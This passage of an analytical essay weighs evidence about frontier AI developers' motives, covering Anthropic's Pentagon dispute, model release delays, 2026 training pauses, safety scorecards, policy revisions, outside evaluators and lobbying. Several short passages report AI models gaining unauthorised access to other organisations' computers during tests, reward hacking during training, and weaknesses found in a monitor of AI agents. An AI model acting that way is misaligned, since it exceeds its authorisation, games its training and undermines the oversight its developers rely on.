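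A candid message also may not reflect its author's considered judgement. During Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in March 2026, another of Amodei's internal messages leaked. Fortune (2026) reported that he apologised for its tone and said he had written it within hours of a chaotic series of announcements, so it did not reflect his "careful or considered views". The Gulf memo is easier to take at face value because it discusses downsides, limits and doubts at some length, and because Qatar's investment less than two months later matched the plan it described.

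The published quotations may also give a skewed picture of the message. Whoever leaked it may have wanted to stop the investment, and reporters naturally chose the most striking lines. The Decoder, Kurko, The Intercept and Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* all quote the text that WIRED obtained, so their agreement is not further evidence that the text is reliable.

The memo is therefore good evidence of what Amodei knew and of the reasons he was prepared to defend to colleagues. It is much weaker evidence that those were his only reasons, because a chief executive who also wanted to be rich, or to beat OpenAI, would be unlikely to say so to the staff whose support he needed.

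## Decisions that gave up revenue: delayed releases, training pauses and the Pentagon dispute

In his memo, Amodei explained why Anthropic would accept money it had misgivings about. Outsiders can learn more about a developer's motives when it turns money down. Frontier developers have held back models, paused training and, in Anthropic's case, sued the US government after refusing to drop two restrictions on military use.

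### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic had a working chatbot months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) says that Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. Anthropic published this explanation after ChatGPT's success had already made the delay look expensive, so it is a retrospective account of the decision.

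*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 CSET brief on costly signals by Helen Toner and her co-authors, uses the delay as a case study. It argues that Anthropic showed it wanted to avoid "frantic corner-cutting" by waiting until another company released a similar product, and accepted a possible loss of revenue to do so. It adds that Anthropic's aim was to promote good norms in the industry, not to recover the money later through a larger market share. An outsider could confirm this claim about motive only from Anthropic's internal discussions in 2022.

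A more ordinary explanation is that Anthropic wasn't ready to release Claude widely. The company was about a year old when it trained the model. A first version usually needs months of work before it is fit to sell, and serving a popular chatbot takes computing power that a small start-up may prefer to use for training. Anthropic's biggest backer, FTX, went bankrupt in the month ChatGPT appeared, and Google invested about $300 million early the next year, soon after Claude reached its first outside users. Anthropic may have been unable to afford a wide release any sooner, but the timing fits its own explanation equally well.

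Lack of readiness doesn't fully explain the delay, because a start-up that needs money has a strong reason to show off its best product, if only in a limited demonstration, and Anthropic didn't. But in mid-2022 nobody knew how popular chatbots would become, so Anthropic probably thought it was giving up much less than it was. The delay is therefore modest evidence, weaker than it seems in hindsight, that the company cared about something besides revenue.

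### Altman's objection to the CSET brief

Toner was a director of OpenAI when the brief came out in October 2023, a month before the board dismissed Altman. The brief praised Anthropic and criticised the rush that ChatGPT had set off. Futurism describes an email, first reported by the New York Times, in which Altman complained that the brief put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote.

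Altman reportedly objected to the damage to OpenAI, not to CSET's judgment of Anthropic. This worry was reasonable, since regulators might well quote a director's published criticism. Toner reportedly told the board that she had been writing for an academic audience and wished she had phrased parts of the brief better.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), considered the objection a pretext. OpenAI's board had six members and could not agree on new ones. With Toner gone, Altman would have needed only Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever for a majority of the remaining five, and could then have chosen her replacement. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* relays a New Yorker report that Altman set directors against one another to force her out, which supports this reading. But Altman could have been sincerely annoyed by the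 brief and also seen an opportunity in it.

Whether Anthropic made a sacrifice in 2022 doesn't depend on which of the two readings is correct. But the quarrel shows how a developer can benefit from its own caution, because praise for its restraint hurts its rivals.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic signed a contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises a later court opinion. The department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, decided in 2026 to stop accepting such limits.

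| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders his department to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth meets Amodei and gives Anthropic until 27 February to agree |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally determines that using Claude presents a "significant supply chain risk" |
| 6 March | The department orders the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days |
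| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocks one of two designations |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. declines to suspend the other |
| 27 August | Lin rules the first designation unlawful |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the second by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

President Trump also ordered all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin concluded the government had violated the company's constitutional rights by retaliating against a critic. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority in Washington,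 found that the department had reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the military considered necessary.

As of 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case, but Morse (2026) predicted that day in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' military work. MeriTalk explained in April that other federal agencies could keep using Claude under Lin's first order, and that contractors could use it for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

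Neither court had to decide why Anthropic refused. Katsas assumed that the company might act on its principles at the military's expense. The department's claim of such a risk is weak evidence that Anthropic's commitment is real. An opponent's belief in a commitment can be good evidence, but the department needed to allege the risk to defend the designation. Lin also noted that the Pentagon kept pursuing work with Anthropic after calling it a danger, which she thought was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

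### The cost of refusing and the return on it

The contract itself was small for Anthropic. Fortune reported in late 2025 that the company expected annualized sales of nearly $10 billion by the end of December and had told investors it could bring in as much as $26 billion in 2026. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full $200 million in a single year, that sum would have been less than 1% of the $26 billion forecast.

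The supply chain label put far more revenue at risk than the loss of the contract, because a defence contractor might find it easier to drop Claude altogether than to keep it out of military projects. *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance* (So, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the court the label was likely to affect its revenue and investors. The judges accepted that the company would probably suffer some irreparable harm, though its interests seemed to them mainly financial. If the label had cost Anthropic a tenth of its forecast revenue, the loss would have been $2.6 billion, or 13 times the value of the contract.

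Refusing also benefited Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported within days that Claude had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, and that critics of OpenAI were urging people to switch. OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic. The Intercept called the dispute a "killer marketing advantage". The effect on recruitment is harder to measure but may have been larger, since many of Anthropic's researchers joined for its mission and some might have left if it had given in.

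Anthropic's revenue then rose from $4.73 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to more than $11.5 billion in the second, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*. The dispute can explain at most part of that growth, because sales had already been growing very quickly. But the label did not cripple the company. At the rate of sales Anthropic reported in July, $200 million was a little over a day's revenue.

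Under the separating condition, the refusal is informative only if a profit-driven company would have expected to lose more than it gained by refusing. The test depends on what Anthropic expected on 26 February, before it knew about the app rankings or the label's actual effects. The table below uses invented figures and assumes that a principled refusal would bring in $0.5 billion of extra business and that a label would cost $2 billion.

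| What the company expected | Expected cost of refusing | Would a profit-driven company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| To lose only the contract | $0.2 billion | Yes |
| A one-in-ten chance of the label as well | $0.4 billion | Yes, narrowly |
| An even chance of the label as well | $1.2 billion | No |

Anthropic's conduct after 3 March is better evidence of its motives than the original refusal, because by then it knew about the label. The Pentagon was still interested in working with the company, so Amodei could probably have reached a settlement by dropping the two restrictions. He kept them, and Anthropic was still in court seven months later. But by March the company's new reputation depended on holding out, and giving in would have angered its staff and its new customers.

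The refusal was also narrow. Anthropic wanted military business, and The Intercept writes that its technology helped the United States to bomb Tehran. A company that cared only about its reputation might have refused the same two uses, since most people find autonomous weapons and mass surveillance alarming. But fighting the government that regulates it, a few months before selling shares to the public, is a risky way for a company to improve its reputation. A likelihood ratio of about 3 in favour of a mission as the motive seems defensible, and would move an observer from 50% to 75%. The refusal is weaker evidence against prestige as a motive, because standing up to the Pentagon made Amodei famous.

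OpenAI's decision to sign is even weaker evidence of its motives. A mission-driven company might also have signed, thinking that the military would use AI anyway and that it was better to be involved, which is a version of the stay-at-the-frontier argument. But the speed of the deal suggests that OpenAI saw its rival's punishment as an opportunity.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some training in the summer of 2026 after their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. Most of the interruptions affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks by trial and error, with rewards for success.

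OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced on 18 August that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run remained on hold. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no total. It estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work, a recurring expense.

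The largest run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). This is probably the run Nolan described in September as the start of training for a model significantly more powerful than Astra. By then OpenAI had also released Astra, about a month after first announcing that it was slowing the model down.

Anthropic's pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reported that the company had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described pausing only higher-risk training tasks for several weeks and halting outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills. Most of this work had resumed by 31 August.

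A profit-driven company would also have paused. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems, which exposed OpenAI to lawsuits. Both developers were preparing to sell shares, and a second incident would have alarmed investors. They also slowed down around the same time, so neither lost much ground to the other. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) pointed out that neither was stopping, and Gizmodo accused the industry of claiming to support a slowdown while continuing to train new models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed predictable, verifiable pacing.

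Anthropic's earlier steps are harder to attribute to public pressure. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to earn rewards without doing the task. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. That spring it also moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features.

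These steps predate the July incidents, and Anthropic gained little publicity from them at the time. But they also had commercial benefits, since reward hacking makes a model less useful to customers and better security protects valuable secrets. The cost was probably modest too, since Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter that included the freeze. Losing three days of training is a much smaller sacrifice than cancelling a model.

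Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented OpenAI as the company that had given way, because Anthropic had recently said that it saw no need to slow down. If Anthropic's summer pause had already begun, the company was slowing part of its work without saying so or seeking credit. That would make reputation a less likely motive for the pause, but it would also mean that Anthropic's public position was misleading.

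### Models that developers withheld

Developers have occasionally kept a finished model from the public. These cases differ in how much money was at stake and who made the decision.

| Model | What the developer did | Commercial cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) | Released it in stages over most of the year | Very small, as OpenAI had no product to sell |
| Google's Imagen (2022) | Announced an image generator without releasing it | Unclear, as the market was new |
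| Meta's Voicebox (2023) | Announced a speech generator without releasing it | Small beside Meta's advertising income |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Gave access only to selected partners | Potentially large |
| OpenAI's Astra (August 2026) | Slowed development and release for about a month | Potentially large, but brief |

Google and Meta both cited the risk of misuse. But neither depended on the model for income, and both were large advertising companies with reputations to protect, so a profit-driven company could easily have made the same choice.

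Mythos Preview is the most informative case in the table. According to Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026), Anthropic announced that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic limited access to a consortium that could use the model to repair software before attackers had anything comparable. Since a developer recovers much of a model's training cost in the first few months, selling its best model to so few customers could have cost Anthropic a lot of money.

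Limited access also has commercial explanations. It lets a company reserve scarce computing power for its most valuable customers, and news that a model is too dangerous to sell is good publicity for its maker. *How Anthropic Courted Trump*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argues that Anthropic's caution has always matched its competitive interests, and adds that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 normally despite similar hacking skills, with no known trouble afterwards. But if Mythos was no more dangerous than GPT-5.5, Anthropic gave up sales it could safely have made, which a company that puts safety first will sometimes do by mistake.

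OpenAI delayed Astra because its own written policy required stronger safeguards for a model with such advanced hacking skills. The delay is therefore better evidence that OpenAI keeps some promises than that it voluntarily gave up income.

Government pressure can also produce a delay that looks like restraint. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati, in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*, report that officials requested a gradual release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. Complying with such a request shows that a company wants good relations with the government, which developers with almost any motive would want. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes repeated changes in the government's approach to Mythos. An observer therefore needs to know who decided on a restriction before using it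 as evidence about the developer.

### Publicity and wealth

Companies announce their refusals and rarely mention when they chose revenue. In the invented example of a refused contract, a mission-driven developer refused 30% of the time and a profit-driven one 5%, so a single refusal had a likelihood ratio of 6. But if each company faces 20 such decisions and publicises any refusal, the mission-driven developer will almost certainly have at least one, and the profit-driven developer will have a 64% chance of having one. Seeing at least one publicised refusal then has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6.

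This problem affects the Pentagon dispute less than it affects a company's own announcements, because court proceedings exposed both sides' conduct. But Anthropic helped make the dispute public. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes Lin's finding that the department was punishing the company for criticising the department's contracting position in the press. A refusal that a company kept private, and that outsiders learned about years later from court exhibits, would be stronger evidence because the company could not have made it to win praise.

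A company can also give up a given sum more easily as it grows richer. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, an essay on the software blog Tech Trenches, makes this argument about Anthropic. In the second quarter of 2025, just before it signed the $200 million Pentagon contract, Anthropic had revenue of $787 million, so the contract was worth about a quarter of that. A year later, $200 million was less than 2% of its quarterly revenue. Walking away in 2025 would therefore have been a harder test of its principles.

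Poorer developers deserve some allowance for the same reason. A company that will run out of money without a contract may accept the contract for the sake of its mission, since it can't do safety research if it closes. A developer with billions in the bank can't use that excuse for accepting the same contract, though it may still say that it needs the money to stay at the frontier.

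## Safety promises checked against what companies did

Refusals as public as Anthropic's are rare, but frontier developers have made dozens of safety promises since 2023. Outsiders can compare those promises with later conduct by scoring many companies against one list or by following a single promise from its wording to its outcome.

### Scoring the White House commitments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous abilities, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy of a model. They set no penalty for companies that broke them.

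Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what all 16 companies had done by the end of 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and defined what counted as a yes. For example, one commitment mentioned empowering trust and safety teams. A company earned that point if it publicly identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. The researchers then searched the companies' own published documents, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports.

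Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the full team settled the rest. Companies earned about half of the points, and two people who handed out points at random at that rate would agree about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. The scorers attributed much of their disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

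Companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%. Apple scored lowest with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. OpenAI led Anthropic by one indicator out of 30, which is too little to rank the two when the scorers disagreed so often.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16, including Meta, scored zero, none earned all three points, and the average was 17%. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9% in one place, but their scores for individual companies fit only the lower figure.) Companies have a good reason to withhold details of their security, which could help a thief, but total silence was not necessary, since for each of the three indicators at least one company published something.

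Some of the other points took the companies little effort. All 16 reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them. Companies that made no images or audio automatically passed the four indicators on labelling AI-generated media. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. By contrast, only Google and Inflection earned the point for empowering trust and safety teams.

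The scores can't show whether the promises changed anything, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. A profit-driven company would also test its models and describe their abilities. Wang and colleagues recommend that, some months after making a promise, companies publish a report on what they did because of it.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies using expert judgement instead of a checklist. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026, sorted it into 37 indicators in six domains, and asked seven outside experts for grades from A+ to F. The experts graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much each indicator should count. No company received an overall grade above C+.

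| Developer | White House score, end of 2024 | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | B- | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | D+ | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D | F |

All five developers in the table received better grades for publishing information than for planning for AI systems that might escape human control. Reviewers found that even the leading developers had "no explicit safety strategy" for such systems. These grades are harder to check than the White House scores because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the reviewers agreed. Wang and colleagues published a reason and a reference for every White House score.

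The institute also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions on topics such as whistleblowing and outside testing. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. xAI did not reply, for the first time since the index began, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators. Another is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with that policy or ignoring the survey, even though neither makes its models more dangerous.

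Both exercises mainly measure disclosure. Suppose a careful but secretive company takes 24 of 30 recommended precautions and documents 10 of them, while a more open company takes 15 and documents them all. The careful company would score 33% and the open one 50%. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. It left model weight security out of its index because companies disclose so little about it.

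A high score is therefore better evidence that a company explains itself than that it is safe. Openness is slight evidence of a public-spirited motive, since a company that wants scrutiny has to publish something. But the institute notes that several developers published fuller safety policies as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached, which a company would do whatever its motive.

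### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the safety team that Jan Leike helped to lead, and pledged to give it, over four years, 20% of the computing power the company had secured to date. The pledge was smaller than it sounded because it didn't include computing power OpenAI secured later. If the company's total grew tenfold, the pledged amount would be only 2% of it.

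Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI never gave the team the promised resources and disbanded it within a year, after both of its leaders had resigned. OpenAI said that it would spread the work across its other research groups. It did not announce a change to the pledge, and it has not published how much computing power those groups used on the problem.

Like Leike's complaint, the shortfall alone can't show whether OpenAI's leaders put revenue or the mission first. Unexpected demand for ChatGPT would be a weak excuse, because the chatbot had been out for seven months and was already very popular when OpenAI made the pledge. The silence is harder to excuse than the shortfall, because a company that had honestly misjudged its supply could have said so and offered a smaller share. The pledge had also helped OpenAI present itself as a good place for safety researchers to work. The episode is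 modest evidence that OpenAI's leaders valued the announcement more than the research. The evidence would be stronger if outsiders knew who had refused the team's requests and why.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, whatever its rivals did. This is one of the most demanding promises a frontier developer has made, because Anthropic could have lost its place at the frontier by keeping it.

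The company has since changed the policy several times. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, saying the shorter interval encouraged rushed tests. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, days before it released the first model covered by that standard. The largest change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause with one that depends on competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while rivals pressed ahead would not help anyone.

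*AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) attributes the February change to competitive pressure, which is close to Kaplan's own explanation. One Future of Life Institute reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". According to the institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pause commitments, and if each company will pause only when the others do, none is obliged to pause first.

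In the same month, Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions on military use, at the risk of a damaging government label. Together, the two decisions fit a company that will give up revenue for a principle but not its position at the frontier. They fit less well with a company that cares only about money, or with one that treats its safety promises as absolute.

Version 3.0 also made some of Anthropic's claims easier to check, because the company now publishes regular reports on its models' risks and lets outsiders review those reports. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, reviewed part of the first report in May and judged that its conclusion was not adequately supported, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with imprecise questions.

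The second report, in August, shows why such reviews matter. A developer that judges its own models against a threshold has an interest in finding that they fall short of it. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. The public sentence conveyed more confidence than the company had, though it was not false. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

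### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. It deleted both promises in February 2025. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, explained that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should win. They argued that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security.

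Google withdrew its promise openly, whereas OpenAI let its pledge of computing power lapse. Anyone who had relied on Google's promise at least knew it had ended. But Google faced no penalty beyond some bad publicity, so the promise constrained the company only for as long as it wanted to keep it.

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military work between 2024 and 2026. Because four rivals made the same change within about two years, a shared cause is more likely than four unrelated ones. That cause could be competition for defence contracts or a sincere and widely shared fear of China, so the timing alone is not enough to identify the motive.

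### Telling revision from retreat

Companies should sometimes change their promises. Nobody in 2023 knew exactly how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and keeping a useless test merely for consistency would make nobody safer. The reason a company gives for a change helps show whether it is improving a promise or retreating from it. Anthropic's explanation for testing less often was about the quality of the tests, so outsiders could ask whether later tests were better. When Anthropic weakened its promise to pause, it pointed to its rivals, and Google pointed to its own when it removed its pledge on weapons.

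A reason of that kind can still be honest, because a company in an assurance game wants everyone to pause but sees little point in pausing alone. Such a company should be willing to say which competitors matter, what they would have to do, and who would decide whether they had done it. The institute complains that the companies' recent calls for a joint pause leave out what would trigger one, what would end it and who would judge. Until a developer specifies those terms, its conditional promise commits it to almost nothing.

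The timing of a change is also evidence of motive. Loosening a rule days before a release raises the suspicion that the company did it because the rule was in the way. If the company loosens the rule long before it would restrict anything, it probably has some other reason. Anthropic's change of May 2025 looks suspicious by this test.

The direction of the changes also matters, because a company that is learning should sometimes discover that its safeguards were too weak. If it were equally likely to tighten or loosen a policy at each revision, the chance of five loosenings in a row would be about 3%. This assumption favors critics, since a company's first promises may have been too strict in several ways at once. Anthropic's record is mixed, as it weakened its promise to pause and added outside reviews in the same period.

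### Staff and money as evidence of priorities

Budgets and staffing show priorities that a company may not put in writing. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made what she calls a rough estimate of safety staffing at the leading developers. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, her estimate was about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4%.

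Both numbers are uncertain. Mentat points out that the estimate does not define safety work. About 200 of the 373 were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 for Anthropic and Google DeepMind together. A count of full-time specialists also leaves out the many other employees who spend part of their time on safety. If the 150 or so engineers whom Anthropic moved to security, reliability and privacy in the spring of 2026 counted as safety staff, the total would rise by 40%. The number of employees may also be wrong, since LinkedIn later listed about 10,000 people at OpenAI alone.

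Even an exact figure would be hard to interpret. The 11,000 include lawyers, salespeople and office managers, so it would be fairer to compare safety researchers with the researchers who make models more capable. Even a mission-driven developer must employ many people to build and sell its models if it wants to stay at the frontier. Comparing companies is more useful, because they all face that pressure. By Olson's figures, OpenAI has dozens of times as many safety staff as xAI, and differences in definition are unlikely to explain that gap.

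Another approach is to count publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 from Anthropic and 233 Google DeepMind papers into safety research, capabilities research and other topics. This method probably overstates the share of safety work, because companies gain goodwill by publishing safety research and have commercial reasons to keep secret any discovery that makes their models more capable.

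### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders could check promises far better if they worked inside the companies. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees, without waiting for competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started. By then the company had also signed a White House accord in which developers promised to work with independent evaluators, so the October announcement is weaker evidence of motive than Amodei's earlier commitment.

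*Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, by the Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), describes the terms on which Anthropic gives six METR researchers company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk team. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in a few categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of its model design. METR may tell readers whether it considers a removal justified, without revealing what was removed.

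OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay matters more in AI than in most industries because a report published three months late may describe a model the company has already replaced.

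On 5 November, after 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR published its first assessment from inside the company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but disclosed that the company had removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic could remove anything not already public from that assessment, a much broader power than the October terms describe. METR's later reports will show whether the narrower terms make a difference.

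Anthropic said that the missing details could help other developers move faster. Brinsa quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as accepting that the removals made METR's work harder to check. A company that feared a race and one that wanted to protect its lead would both have hidden these details, so the removals are weak evidence of which kind Anthropic is. METR's freedom to report the removals is better evidence, because Anthropic agreed to a rule that let its evaluator embarrass it, and METR's report did embarrass it.

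Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can restrain Anthropic, arguing that it has too few staff, is too close socially to the people it assesses and has no power that Anthropic can't take away. Each point has some merit. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR supplied the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, and that one member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR took no payment, but acknowledged that it could lose access later if it criticised a company's redactions. Its blunt review in May suggests that this worry has not stopped it from being critical so far.

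Evaluators also need something specific to evaluate. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, observes that companies seldom make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly prove or disprove, and that there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. Narrower questions are easier to answer. Bot Mutiny also describes a three-week exercise inside OpenAI in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR had not verified the fixes.

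METR had also planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, which is a similarly definite question. Anthropic dropped that check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. It may have had a reasonable motive, since much research serves both purposes and the company guards its computing figures closely. But METR could have published a percentage without revealing the total, and a company would have had good reason to allow that if the percentage were flattering.

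## Calls for regulation compared with lobbying and political spending

Developers could weaken most of their safety promises without penalty. A law would penalize them for doing so and would bind their rivals too, which is roughly what the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" say they want. But a company gives up little by asking for regulation in general. Outsiders can learn more from its position once legislators have written a bill that it must support, oppose or try to change.

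### OpenAI in Washington and Brussels

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems and could "take that license away". He then toured world capitals calling for global rules. In June 2023 TIME published European Commission records showing what OpenAI had asked for while the European Union was drafting its AI Act. The records were obtained through freedom of information requests.

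The draft EU AI Act placed its strictest duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* that three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in June 2022 and told them they worried that general-purpose systems would fall into this category. In September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page white paper arguing that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself. OpenAI also asked them to scrap an amendment covering systems whose output could pass for human work, and to exempt uses such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions.

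The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023, before the final negotiations, matched much of what OpenAI had asked for. Parliament left out the amendment, added an exemption for minor uses, and gave the makers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties. But Microsoft and Google had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose systems, so the match does not prove that OpenAI caused the changes.

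The White Paper also doesn't necessarily conflict with Altman's testimony. OpenAI wrote it eight months before he testified, and before releasing ChatGPT. Someone could consistently want licences for systems far more powerful than GPT-3 and think GPT-3 itself needed only light rules.

Two details are harder to reconcile with a wish for strong regulation. The month he testified, Altman said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the warning. And a Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI's staff never explained in the 2022 meeting what good regulation would look like. The White Paper described OpenAI's own precautions at length, but Daniel Leufer of the campaign group Access Now complained that the company refused to let legislators make such precautions a legal minimum. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its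 comments and that it supported the EU's goal. A company mainly worried about the technology would probably have been as specific about the rules it wanted as about those it didn't, so the documents are modest evidence that OpenAI's priority in 2022 was to limit its own obligations.

### Three state bills

American developers have faced similar choices over state laws. California's SB 1047 would have required safety tests before release, a way to shut models down, and "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes. SB 53, its milder successor, requires large developers to publish safety policies and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements.

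| Developer | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | RAISE Act (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules instead | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules | Welcomed it and called for a federal law |
| Anthropic | Sought amendments, then judged that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it | Welcomed it and called for a federal law |
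| Google | Opposed it | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it |
| Meta | Opposed it, partly because of its effect on open models | Did not endorse it | Did not endorse it |
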